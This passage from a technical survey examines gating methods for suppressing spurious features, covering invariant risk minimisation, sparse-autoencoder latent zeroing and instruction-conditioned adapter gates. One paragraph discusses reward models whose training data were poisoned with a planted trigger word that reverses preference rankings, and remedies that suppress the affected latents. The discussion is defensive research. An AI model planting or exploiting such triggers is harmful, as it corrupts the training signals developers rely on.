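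ZIN's accuracy depends on the choice of side information. In predicting land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere, standard training reached 58.3% accuracy, ZIN with climate variables 62.5% and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the climate variables, which help predict land cover directly and so violate the first condition. Another test involved recognising smiles in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN was given other attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one such attribute, the same as standard training, and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0%.

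These experiments used ordinary neural networks without the mask, and the theorem does not cover nonlinear feature extractors in general. The experiments show that the conditions are a useful guide for choosing side information, but not that a learned gate would satisfy those conditions.

### Retraining the gates in each new environment

A hospital may join a project after the model has trained on data from another. Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, designed a sigmoid gate for this situation. It multiplies each extracted feature φ_j by two factors:

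z_j = m_j · σ(a_j) · φ_j(x).

The first factor, m_j, is a hard mask that starts at 1. Every L updates, the algorithm sets it to 1 if σ(a_j) is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A stricter version also requires m_j to have been 1 already, so a removed feature cannot return. With the mask, a logit of −3 lets through none of the feature instead of the usual 5%, while a logit of 3 still lets through 95%. The algorithm always keeps a minimum number of features open so that the network doesn't collapse.

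Even in the looser version, a closed gate is unlikely to reopen. When m_j is 0, changing a_j has no effect on z_j, so the gate logit gets no gradient from either the task loss or the penalty. A clipped Gaussian gate can reopen because of its noise, but that mechanism is absent here.

The loss is the task loss plus λH(z), where H(z) is the entropy of the gated features. The network is deterministic, so this entropy equals the amount of information the features carry about the input. Alesiani and colleagues estimate it from the similarities between the examples in a batch. They arrange these similarities in a matrix, scale it so that its eigenvalues μ_i add up to 1, and compute

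H = log₂(Σ μ_i^α) / (1 − α),

where α is a chosen constant. If all the examples look alike after gating, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If n examples all look completely different, the eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is log₂ n.

In the first environment, the extractor, classifier and gates train together. In each later environment, the extractor and classifier stay frozen and only the gate logits train, with the same loss on the new data. With the stricter mask, gate closures accumulate across environments, unlike in designs where each environment has its own gates.

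The main test is a sequential version of coloured MNIST in which the network classifies digits as even or odd. The colour disagrees with the label in 40% of images in the first environment, 10% in the last and 90% in the test environment. After two environments, the gated network scored 55.1% on the test images, compared with 24.4% for standard training and 24.8% for invariant risk minimisation, which needs data from all its environments at once. With six environments, the scores were 53.3%, 22.9% and 13.9%.

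Alesiani and colleagues conclude that the gates drop spurious features and select the ones most relevant to the task. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a network that read the shapes perfectly would score 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. The gated network scored 55.1%, only about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect shape reading. Of its 30.7-point advantage over standard training, 25.6 points could come from ignoring colour and guessing. A network that follows shape on about 69% of images and colour on the other 31% could also score 55.1%, so the score doesn't show how much of either feature the gates kept.

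Results on other data sets are no stronger. The gated network scored 55.1% on coloured pictures of clothing, 47.5% on Japanese characters and 49.3% on Latin letters, where the ideal was again 75%. Its training accuracy of 65% to 80% means that it kept something predictive, but this may have been colour, which also predicts the training labels. The best evidence that the gates keep core features comes from a simulation with ten core and ten spurious inputs. The error on the core part of the model fell from 66% to 14%, while the error on the spurious part fell only to 43%.

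Part of the gain may also come from freezing the network. In the first environment, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 60%, and freezing preserves what the classifier learned there. Standard training continues into later environments, where colour is right 90% of the time. None of the six methods in the comparison froze its network. The entropy penalty doesn't measure stability and may favour the wrong feature. A colour with two values carries at most one bit of information, while a digit's shape can carry much more.

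### Penalising information about the environment

Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, penalise information about the environment directly. In their method, Hierarchical Causal Dropout, a small network computes one sigmoid gate for each channel of an image network:

gates = σ(W₂ · ReLU(BN(W₁z))).

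Here z is the list of average channel activities and BN is batch normalisation, which standardises values within a batch. The gates differ from image to image. The loss penalises mutual information between the gated features and the environment label, rewards mutual information between the gated features and the class label, and adds a uniform penalty on open gates. Because the environment penalty applies after gating, it also covers any information about the environment that the gates themselves pass on. As in other designs, the penalties start small.

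Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node images from five medical centres. Pei and colleagues combined their features with four training methods and detected tumours with 84.3% to 86.6% accuracy. The same methods reached 71.6% to 76.1% with features from standard training. On iWildCam, which contains animal photographs from 323 camera sites, the ranges were 31.1% to 33.1% with their features and 28.5% to 28.8% with the standard ones.

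These are the most realistic tests of gating by environment described so far, but they don't isolate the effect of the gates. The full method also mixes the visual styles of different images and trains the features to stay the same when the style changes, and no comparison removes only the gates.

Removing all information about the environment can also harm core features. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system than in the other. A perfect pneumonia detector would therefore provide much information about where an X-ray came from, and this penalty would push the detector's gate towards zero. Invariant risk minimisation avoids this because it compares the relation between feature and label across environments, rather than how often the feature occurs. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress core signals that correlate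 with the environment, and they include the style training partly to prevent this.

### Whether sparsity can identify spurious features

Zhai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *CaberNet*, rely more heavily on sparsity. Their model predicts the energy use of heating and air conditioning in offices from eight inputs, such as outdoor temperature, light and air pressure. Each input i has one trainable number α_i, the same for all buildings, and a score f_i = σ(α_i). Two penalties act on the scores:

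λ₁ Σ f_i + λ₂ Σ [−f_i log f_i − (1 − f_i) log(1 − f_i)].

The first is an L1 penalty, which pushes every score down by the same rule. The second is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability f_i, which is largest at 0.5, so minimising it pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Together they create a tipping point at f = σ(λ₁/λ₂), pushing scores below it towards 0 and scores above it towards 1. With equal weights, the tipping point is 0.73. All scores start at 0.5025, which is below the tipping point unless λ₁ is less than a hundredth of λ₂. An input can then reach the upper group only if the task loss pushes its score past the tipping point.

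However, CaberNet multiplies the inputs by softmax weights, e^(α_i) / Σ e^(α_k), rather than by the scores. These weights always add up to 1. Lowering every α_i by the same amount reduces all the scores but leaves the weights unchanged, because the weights depend only on the differences between the α_i.

Three other parts of CaberNet's training do compare environments or shape the internal features. They give difficult buildings less weight in the loss, penalise differences in loss between environments, and discourage correlations among the internal features. The data cover six office floors, two in each of three Chinese cities, and each test held out one floor. CaberNet's average error was 0.178, where 0 is perfect, against 0.231 for the best rival and 0.236 for a plain recurrent network. The training data always included the other floor in the same city, so the test was easier than one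 on a new building in a new climate.

Removing the gate, the penalty on loss differences and the penalty on correlated features together raised the error to 0.206, so this ablation can't isolate the gate's contribution. In a separate test with a smaller network, removing only the penalty on correlated features raised the error from 0.192 to 0.207. Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the gate.

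Zhai and colleagues argue that the task loss pushes strongly predictive inputs above the tipping point, while weak spurious cues stay below it. They also defend keeping some weight on the inputs below it, since a weak input can stand in for something unmeasured. Light, for example, received a high weight, which they attribute to its being a substitute for the time of day. They compared CaberNet with a method that drew a causal graph and then dropped every input outside the selected set. That method had an average error of 0.242, which they attribute partly to the loss of such substitutes. The inputs ranked similarly in all six tests, which they take as a sign that the relations are stable.

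This is a good case for soft selection, but it doesn't show that sparsity separates spurious inputs from weak ones. Both penalties treat every input alike, so a strong spurious input can pass the tipping point and a weak core input can fall short of it. Results from Zhou and colleagues support this objection. On coloured MNIST, a mask without a penalty for instability scored 23.5%, almost the same as standard training. The similar rankings are also less informative than they seem, because any two of the six training sets shared four of their five floors. Even the lower group kept its influence. Air pressure was in that group, but in a version with five internal features, it was among the three strongest inputs to four of them.

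In *Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations*, Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues (2026) assume nearly the opposite, that the features contributing most to a confident prediction are the likely shortcuts. Their method, Alignment-Gated Suppression, has no trained gate and needs no environments. For each feature and class, it keeps a running average of the product of the feature's value, its weight and the model's confidence in the correct class. After five passes through the data, it shrinks the weights of the 20% of features with the highest averages for each class by 5% at every update, and all weights by a further 0.25%. A weight that stayed in the top group for 100 updates would fall to about 0.5% of its size if the task loss did not rebuild it.

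On the waterbird photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with standard training to 80.9%, although an older method that retrains on misclassified examples reached 85.0%. On photographs of faces in which gender correlated with hair colour, accuracy on the examples that broke the pattern rose from 52.5% to 94.0%. In an ablation on the waterbirds, removing the confidence factor lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 73.9%.

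Training needs no group labels, but Dwivedi and colleagues generally needed them to choose between models, which they did by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also warn that the method can shrink core features when the model's confidence comes from those features. CaberNet would give such features more weight, whereas Alignment-Gated Suppression would give them less. Each rule can succeed on data that suit it. This is expected from the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues, because without information about environments, the choice of features depends on an assumption built into the method.

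### When environments fail as a signal

Environments also fail as a signal when they are too similar. If colour in coloured MNIST agreed with the label in 86% and 84% of images, instead of 90% and 80%, the differences from the average would be one-fifth as large and the IRMv1 penalty 1/25 as large. λ would then have to exceed about 460, instead of 19, for shape alone to have the lower total loss. At that scale, chance differences between samples could easily look like instability in a core feature.

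Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that the problem holds more generally. If the total training loss is at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the slope can change. Any model with a low enough training loss therefore has a small penalty, whichever features it uses.

The simulated data had five core inputs, which caused the label, and five spurious inputs, which were noisy copies of the label. Each environment had its own noise level. The table gives the average squared error of the weights that IRMv1 learned as the two training environments became more alike.

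| Noise levels | Error on core weights | Error on spurious weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

A model that ignored the core inputs would have an error of 1 on their weights, so IRMv1 did worse than that in the last case. Yoshida and Slavakis proposed a penalty that exaggerates the differences between environments. It reduced the error on the core weights to 0.22 in the first two cases, but only to 1.01 in the last.

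Natural collections of images may also lack the kind of differences that show which gates to close. In one set of tests, IRMv1 raised accuracy on coloured MNIST from 30.9% to 64.7%. On two collections that vary mainly in the style or source of the pictures, it scored 75.5% and 58.4%, while standard training scored 76.7% and 57.7%.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear model, the best solution under the penalty uses spurious features unless there are more environments than spurious features. Data from two hospitals might therefore be enough to identify one spurious feature, but not two. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces coloured MNIST to one bit for shape and one for colour, and shows that the simplified penalty can fail even then. It fails, for example, when shape is wrong 10% of the time in both environments and colour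 is wrong 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other.

No adjustment of the penalty helps if the shortcut is constant. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests invariant risk minimisation on text, varies the strength of its shortcuts between training sets because the method depends on such variation. Lin and colleagues proved that if a spurious feature stays stable under every possible division of the data, it adds nothing to the penalty and improves the predictions, so the mask that includes it has a lower loss than the correct one. If every hospital sent its suspected cancers to the 3-tesla machine, the penalty would not distinguish field strength from the lesion, and adding more hospitals that did the same would not change the result.

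## The view that people or language models must say what is spurious

Some researchers want people, or language models standing in for them, to judge which features are spurious. In their view, whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for, and training data do not contain that information. For example, even if every hospital sends its suspected cancers to the same kind of machine, a radiologist who knows how the hospitals assign patients can point out that the machine is not a sign of disease.

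*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) argues that a signal can be a problem simply because nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts the label. The paper's test case uses short professional biographies from a dataset called Bias in Bios. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the same texts and labels could train a classifier for either profession or gender. Gender is a shortcut if the user wants to predict profession, but it is the core feature if the user wants to predict gender. An algorithm that sees only the biographies and the labels cannot determine which one the user wants.

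This argument uses "spurious" in a broader sense. So far the word has meant a feature that stops helping, or misleads, where the model is used. But most nurses are women, so gender may keep predicting profession in every environment, and comparing environments would then leave the gate for gender open. Closing it anyway is a decision about how the model ought to work, and it may reduce accuracy.

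Chung and colleagues, who designed the adapter gates of *FiLoRA*, support this view with measurements of mutual information, the average amount that knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. They used film posters and plots labelled by genre (MM-IMDb) and two sets of recordings of actors labelled by emotion (CREMA-D and RAVDESS). Several of the 20 groups of features with the most information about the label consisted mainly of features annotated as spurious. In CREMA-D, surface appearance and visual effects carried more information about the emotion than small facial movements did, and in RAVDESS, surface appearance carried about as much as facial expression.

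The result rules out choosing gates by how well each feature predicts the pooled labels, but it is not evidence against comparing environments. That method looks for changes in the relation between a feature and the label, however strong the relation is. The biographies are the harder case for the data-driven view because the relation never changes in them.

### Gates that follow an instruction

With *FiLoRA*, a user says what is spurious in an instruction such as "ignore the background". A small transformer encodes the instruction as a list of numbers, a linear layer maps the list to one logit for each group of adapter weights, and a sigmoid turns each logit into a gate. In every layer, each gate multiplies what its group adds to the frozen weights. The gates depend only on the instruction, so they are the same for every film and stay fixed while the model writes a caption.

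The optional gate penalty pushes gates open or closed to follow an instruction. If the instruction is to use the plot and ignore the poster's style, the penalty's coefficient c is +1 (closed) for the appearance group, −1 (open) for the semantic group and 0 for groups the instruction does not concern. With c = −1, the gate opens unless opening it raises the task loss by more than λ per unit.

This penalty is weak, so the gates learn mostly from the labels. Every training example has a true label and a spurious proxy label, both from the same list of genres or emotions. Chung and colleagues obtained the proxy by asking a frozen vision-language model to guess the genre from restricted cues such as the poster's colours, lettering and layout. For the actors, the cues were things like pitch, loudness and coarse visual attributes. The model trains towards the true label if the instruction emphasises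 core evidence, and towards the proxy if it emphasises spurious evidence. Only the wording of the instruction shows which target applies, so the model can lower its loss by linking the wording to the appropriate adapters. The proxy labels are imperfect because they partly agree with the true ones and the labelling model may use evidence it was supposed to ignore.

People therefore choose the categories of evidence, while models write the roughly 1,000 instructions for each data set and supply the proxy labels.

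To test the effect, Chung and colleagues measured how much the log probability of the true label changes with a small change in gate g_k, |∂ log p(y | x, I) / ∂g_k|, where I is the instruction. They averaged this sensitivity over the core groups and over the spurious groups.

| Measure | Instruction to focus on core evidence | Neutral instruction | Instruction to ignore core evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
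| Core sensitivity | 0.184 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| Spurious sensitivity | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Ratio of core to spurious | 2.59 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The one-sentence instruction changes the ratio almost sixfold. More complicated wording weakens the effect. The ratio is about 2.6 for template instructions, 2.1 for paraphrases and 1.8 for instructions that combine several demands.

However, these ratios do not measure how much each group contributes to the prediction. In a linear model with output Σ g_k w_k x_k, group k contributes g_k w_k x_k, but the derivative with respect to its gate g_k is w_k x_k, which does not depend on how open the gate is. A group can therefore have a high sensitivity even when its gate is nearly closed. On the film data, changing the instruction from focusing on a group to ignoring it moved the gates by 0.42 for core groups and 0.47 for spurious ones, about half of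 the full range.

Chung and colleagues also varied how they grouped the adapters. The ratio was 2.47 with groups based on meaning, 1.53 with coarse groups based on the network's components, and 1.08 with random groups. They conclude that meaningful categories help the gates separate core from spurious evidence. The drop from 2.47 to 1.53 is more informative than the drop to 1.08, because random groups have no particular connection to either kind of evidence and would be expected to give a ratio near 1.

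Suppressing visual appearance can remove useful details from a caption. The model described a photograph as a bird standing calmly near the ocean when instructed to focus on semantic content, but as "an animal" standing near the water when instructed to avoid visual appearance. The kind of animal is hardly a spurious detail, but the model recognises it by its appearance. Overall caption quality did not fall. The CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 112.4 with the semantic instruction and 113.1 with appearance suppressed.

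The gates scale only the added weights, so closing them leaves the frozen model's own shortcuts in place. Counteracting such a shortcut requires an adapter that cancels it, and that adapter works only while its gate is open. Measuring sensitivity to the gates cannot show what the frozen part relies on. Removing spurious features from the input is a better test because it affects the whole model. When Chung and colleagues did this, *FiLoRA*'s predictions changed less than those of a fully retrained model, a model with ordinary adapters, or a model that received the instruction only as a prompt.

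### Gates without a stated direction

Members of the same team took a different approach to the penalty. Han, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, compute each gate from the instruction and from the model's current internal state:

g = σ(W_g [e_I ; h_t]).

Here e_I encodes the instruction, h_t is the hidden state at step t, and W_g is a trained matrix. The gates can change with every word the model writes. The loss does not include c_k. Its only term for the gates is their entropy, which pushes each gate towards 0 or 1 with no bias towards either value. The loss therefore doesn't specify which gate the instruction "ignore clothing" should close, and the task loss gives little guidance when the right answer is the same under every instruction.

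The gates moved in the directions the instructions suggested. Han and colleagues measured reliance by disturbing one kind of evidence in the input, for example by changing colours or hiding objects, and recording the change in the log probability of the answer. Unlike sensitivity to a gate, this measure includes reliance that comes from the frozen weights. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, they switched between instructions to focus on semantic content and instructions to focus on appearance. The gates moved by 0.61 on average and reliance by 0.19, while 93.8% of the answers stayed the same. With prompts alone, reliance moved by only 0.06. A shift of 0.19 changes the probability by a factor of about 1.2, so the gates had a modest effect on what the model relied on.

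How far the gates moved was also a poor predictor of how many answers changed. The GQA gates moved only half as far between a neutral and a semantic instruction, by 0.31, yet 10.3% of the answers changed instead of 6.2%. Han and colleagues caution that their groups do not isolate single kinds of evidence, and that suppressing evidence could hide a bias while leaving the output much the same. They do not claim that *GUIDE* guarantees fairness.

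### Reading latents and switching them off

Gates on a model's internal features can reach shortcuts that adapter gates miss. Marks and colleagues did this by hand with a method called SHIFT, on a profession classifier built from the small language model Pythia-70M. Sparse autoencoders first rewrite the model's internal activity as latents. The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much the classifier's output would change if each latent were zero, and keep those with the largest effects, 67 in this case.
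2. Have a person inspect what each of these latents responds to or causes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero, which is a hard gate.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the features that remain.

The table shows percentage accuracy on biographies where gender and profession are balanced. The gender column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

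| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents selected by their effect on gender predictions | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neurons selected in the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT comes within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data, although gender and profession are perfectly correlated in its training set. Comparing environments drawn from that set could not have separated the two. The latents chosen by a person also did 13 points better on the worst group than those chosen statistically, even though the statistical selection used balanced data. This is the best evidence so far that human judgement adds something. The row for neurons shows that the person also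 needs features with clear meanings, because a single neuron often mixes several.

But the experiment involved only two professions and a cue that anyone can recognise. Field strength in the MRI example would be much harder to recognise. If a latent responded to the field strength used for the tumour scans, the images that activated it would have nothing visible in common except tumours, and a reader might well keep it as core.

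Reading latents is also slow, so later work automated the test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) selects the 50 latents most closely tied to the spurious attribute and has a language model filter out those it cannot interpret. The language model judged most of the selected latents interpretable. In *SAEBench*, a classifier trained to predict the spurious attribute picks the latents, without anyone reading them. The score is the share of lost accuracy that comes back:

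(accuracy after zeroing − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy).

By the same formula, SHIFT without retraining recovered (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, of the lost accuracy. The automated tests use statistics to search for latents, but a person still has to decide that gender is spurious and provide gender labels.

A search through an autoencoder's latents can find only the features that the autoencoder has separated. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) starts from the finding that autoencoders trained on the same activity with different initial weights learn partly different latents. A person who reads the latents of only one autoencoder may therefore never see the one that carries the shortcut. In the paper, combining several autoencoders improved the removal of spurious correlations.

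### Labelling the shortcut instead of the latents

A shortcut is often easier to recognise in an image than in a latent. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) use a few images labelled for whether they contain the shortcut. They train a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the classifier's output, correlate each latent with these labels, and set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, leaving the classifier unchanged.

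Their medical test used photographs of skin lesions. A coloured bandage appeared in half of the photographs of benign lesions but only 0.5% of those of malignant ones, so the worst group was malignant lesions with a bandage. The other test used the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The table compares worst-group accuracy in each case with the better result from two methods that use the same labels to rebalance the data. One retrains the last layer, and the other trains on groups of equal size.

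| Data and network | Unmodified | Zeroing, 25 labels per group | Better rival, 25 | Zeroing, 200 labels per group | Better rival, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 27.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 72.1 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |

Zeroing latents works best when labels are scarce and the network is the newer ResNet50. On the skin photographs, with 25 labels per group, it more than doubled that network's worst-group accuracy, while both competing methods lowered it. With AlexNet and more labels, the competing methods are clearly better. An older network may mix the shortcut with core features so thoroughly that the autoencoder can't separate them, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

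The balanced groups matter as much as the labels. In the full training data, a latent for malignancy would correlate with the absence of a bandage. Equal numbers from each group remove that correlation, so the latents for the bandage stand out. Ahsan and colleagues also got 74.3% on the skin photographs with ResNet50 from only benign images, 25 with a bandage and 25 without. Using a single class is useful in medicine, where examples that break the pattern are rare. It would not help with the MRI training set, where neither class contains images from both kinds of machine.

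An even lighter form of judgement is a word. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, work with models that place images and text in the same space. The user names the spurious attributes, for example "male" and "female". Each latent then gets a score, which is the difference in its average activity between images with and without the attribute, multiplied by its similarity to the encoded word. The model itself sorts the images into the two sets. The method, DIAL, removes the high-scoring directions from those images that seem affected:

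new features = e − λ QQᵀe.

Here e is the image's features, Q holds the directions to remove, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a tenth of the spurious part remains. (This λ is a strength of removal, not the weight of a penalty.)

A variant called DIAL+ works without anyone naming the spurious attribute. It looks for latents that often change the prediction in images that lie far from the centre of their predicted class or disagree with their neighbours. In a test of recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy with the larger of two models rose from 73.35% to 85.24% with named attributes and 85.15% without. Naming gender therefore added almost nothing, which counts against the claim that people must always name the shortcut. However, DIAL+ relies instead on an assumption about where biased images lie. That assumption could fail in a set like the paired biographies,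 where a prediction based on gender could lie at the centre of its class and be missed.

### What a learned soft gate would add

SHIFT and the method of Ahsan and colleagues set latents to zero, and DIAL applies one strength to all the directions it removes. A sigmoid gate on each latent could instead suppress it according to how spurious it is judged to be. A reader might give c = 1 to a latent that responds to "she" and c = 0.3 to one for childcare, which reflects gender but may also describe a nurse's work. The gates could then be trained together with the classifier, so that the classifier adapts to the missing features, as it does when SHIFT retrains it.

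Training would also let the data override the reader's judgment. In the paired biographies, a gender latent lowers the training loss, so its gate closes only while λc is larger than that reduction. A hard gate avoids this trade-off. Perfectly paired data cannot correct the reader's mistakes and can only weaken correct judgments, so a soft gate is most useful when the reader is unsure and the training data contain some examples that break the pattern.

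Research on reward models gives an indication of what learned adjustment can gain. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases where a change that preserves the meaning reverses which of two responses scores higher. The changes include paraphrases, added phrases such as a claim that the response is safe, and a trigger word planted when someone poisoned the training data. The human judgement lies in deciding that these changes should not matter. A statistic then finds the latents by how much more active they become, on average, after the change:

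score of latent j = average activity after the change − average activity before it.

One remedy multiplies the highest-scoring latents by a fixed factor of zero or less, which removes or reverses them. The other leaves the latents unchanged and learns a correction to the reward, with a separate weight for each latent. Its loss favours the correct order on altered pairs and penalises any correction on unaltered ones.

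The tests of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B used pairs that the model had ranked correctly until the added phrases reversed its ranking. Fixed suppression restored the right order in 60.5% of these pairs, but accuracy fell from 100% to 74.8% on the unaltered pairs and from 83.0% to 57.9% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Evidently the suppressed latents had also helped the model rank responses correctly. The learned correction restored the right order in 95.2% of the reversed pairs, with accuracy of 93.9% on the unaltered pairs and 82.6% on RewardBench 2, almost the same as without any correction.

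The planted trigger reversed the ranking of the two remedies. On a poisoned model tested with the same collection of conversations, fixed suppression restored 95.1% of the pairs and the learned correction only 21.3%, and neither caused much loss elsewhere. A fixed gate is enough when the shortcut is carried by a few latents that do little else. The learned correction is not a gate, so these results only suggest, by analogy, that trained gates would do less damage when latents have mixed roles.

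### Naming the features to trust

Experts can also name the features that a model should use, rather than the spurious ones. A concept bottleneck model predicts only from such named concepts, such as bone spurs and other findings that a radiologist looks for in a knee X-ray. However, the network that detects the concepts may itself use shortcuts. According to *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, deleting undesirable concepts after training is not enough if that network misses some concepts or mixes them together. The model also cannot use any concept that the experts forgot to name.

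Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, try to keep the forgotten features without admitting shortcuts. They write C for the trusted concepts, U for useful concepts that nobody has named and S for the unknown shortcut. Two assumptions support the method:

- Changing S does not change C. A different scanner does not create a bone spur.
- Once C is known, S adds nothing to the prediction of the label Y.

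Nobody can check either assumption without knowing S. In their example, Y = C + U, and S equals C throughout the training data, so (1 − t)C + U + tS fits that data perfectly for any t. The usual preference for small squared weights gives t = 0.5, which moves half of C's weight to the shortcut S.

Their simpler remedy first fits a model to C alone, then trains a second model on the whole input to predict the remaining error. If U is unrelated to S, so is the remaining error, and the shortcut does not help the second model predict it.

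The other remedy trains everything at once with a penalty that is lenient towards trusted concepts. With θ_c for the weights on C and θ_x for the weights on all other features, the penalty is

J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²),

where ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights and ‖θ_c‖₂² the sum of squared weights. In the example, J is 2.41 at t = 0 and 3.08 at t = 0.5, so the penalty prefers the solution without the shortcut. A gate penalty could imitate this with c = 0 for every trusted feature and c = 1 for everything else. An unnamed but useful feature would then have to reduce the task loss by more than λ to keep its gate open.

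The assumption that S adds nothing beyond C excludes many ordinary shortcuts. In the MRI training set, field strength predicts the label almost perfectly, so it adds much information beyond the lesion. Wang and colleagues choose the largest penalty that does not significantly reduce validation accuracy on the biased data, so their model would keep using field strength. They report that their methods can still help when the assumptions fail, but their proofs cover linear models in which S only duplicates a trusted concept.

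Wang and colleagues also warn that their simpler remedy fails when the shortcut correlates with unnamed concepts. Suppose that C and U in the example have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The first model then predicts 1.5C, because C partly stands in for U. The remaining error is U − 0.5C, and since S equals C in training, the second model can fit it equally well with U − 0.5S. The combined prediction, 1.5C + U − 0.5S, is perfect in training but wrong whenever S and C differ. The joint penalty avoids this mistake, since J rises to 3.62 for that solution. But if the shortcut duplicates U instead of C, the penalty treats the two alike, and the experts' list of trusted concepts provides no way to distinguish them.

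## The view that gates should open and close with circumstances

Researchers can judge a feature by comparing environments or by asking an expert, and most designs then apply that judgment everywhere. Zuo and Wang object to this because a feature whose relation to the label changes may still carry information that the core features lack. A gate that stays closed discards this information even where it is reliable.

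Coloured MNIST shows how much accuracy a permanently closed gate can lose. With the colour gate closed, a classifier can use only shape, which limits it to 75% accuracy. In the test environment, where the colours are reversed, a classifier that knew to reverse its reading of colour would be right 90% of the time. The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues is a more realistic case, since the hospital helps predict pneumonia for as long as the two hospital systems have different pneumonia rates.

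The instruction-conditioned gates of *FiLoRA* also change after training, but a person has to ask for the change. The methods below are designed to infer what change is needed from unlabelled data.

### A feature that helps in one hospital and harms in another

Zuo and Wang trace the problem to causes that nobody measured. If the observed causes account for only part of the label, another feature can stand in for the missing part. Their example is

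Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y,  X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X.

Y is the quantity to predict, C₂ is an observed cause of Y, C₁ is an unobserved cause, and the two ε terms are noise. X has no effect on Y, but X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, so X and C₂ together give a rough estimate of C₁. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, C₁ the state of an organ and X a blood test.

Suppose that in training every cause and noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares prediction is then C₂ without X, and 1.5C₂ + 0.5X with it. Hospital A runs the blood test as in training. Hospital B has a less precise laboratory, where the noise in X has variance 9.

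| Hospital | Squared error without X | Squared error with X | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | Keep X |
| B | 2.0 | 3.5 | Drop X |

The two choices break even at a noise variance of 3. Any permanent verdict on X is wrong in one of the hospitals.

Closing the gate on X leaves the weight on C₂ at 1.5, which is suitable only when the model also uses X. The error in hospital B is then 2.25, compared with 2 for a model fitted without X. Partly closing both gates, to 0.2 on X and 0.73 on C₂, lowers the error to 1.90, the lowest any linear predictor can reach there.

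### Computing gates from unlabelled inputs

The method that Zuo and Wang propose, Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection, sets the gates for a new environment in four steps:

1. Summarise the environment's inputs in a list of numbers, u. These can be means, standard deviations and correlations, or a small network can learn the summary by encoding each observation and averaging the results.
2. Feed u to a gating network, which outputs one gate logit α_j for each feature.
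3. Compute each gate as σ(α_j/τ), where τ is the temperature.
4. Multiply the features by their gates and pass them to a predictor that all environments share.

These steps use no labels, so a hospital can set its gates before anyone there has confirmed a diagnosis. Training does need labels. The gating network, the predictor and any learned summary are trained together to minimise the prediction loss, averaged over the training environments with equal weight. A gate penalty is optional, and there is no judgement signal c_j. If X raises the error in environments where the blood test is noisy, the gradient of the task loss closes the gate for summaries similar to those of the noisy environments. A single gate for all environments would instead be a compromise between them. Zuo and Wang do not treat the trained gates as evidence of which features cause the label.

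A second version of the method, without a sigmoid, uses the pooled data to fit a separate predictor for each subset of the features. It then measures each predictor's error in every training environment and trains a selector, such as a decision tree, to choose or average predictors according to u. Each predictor has its own weights, so dropping X does no extra harm. But the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and the sigmoid version is meant to avoid listing them.

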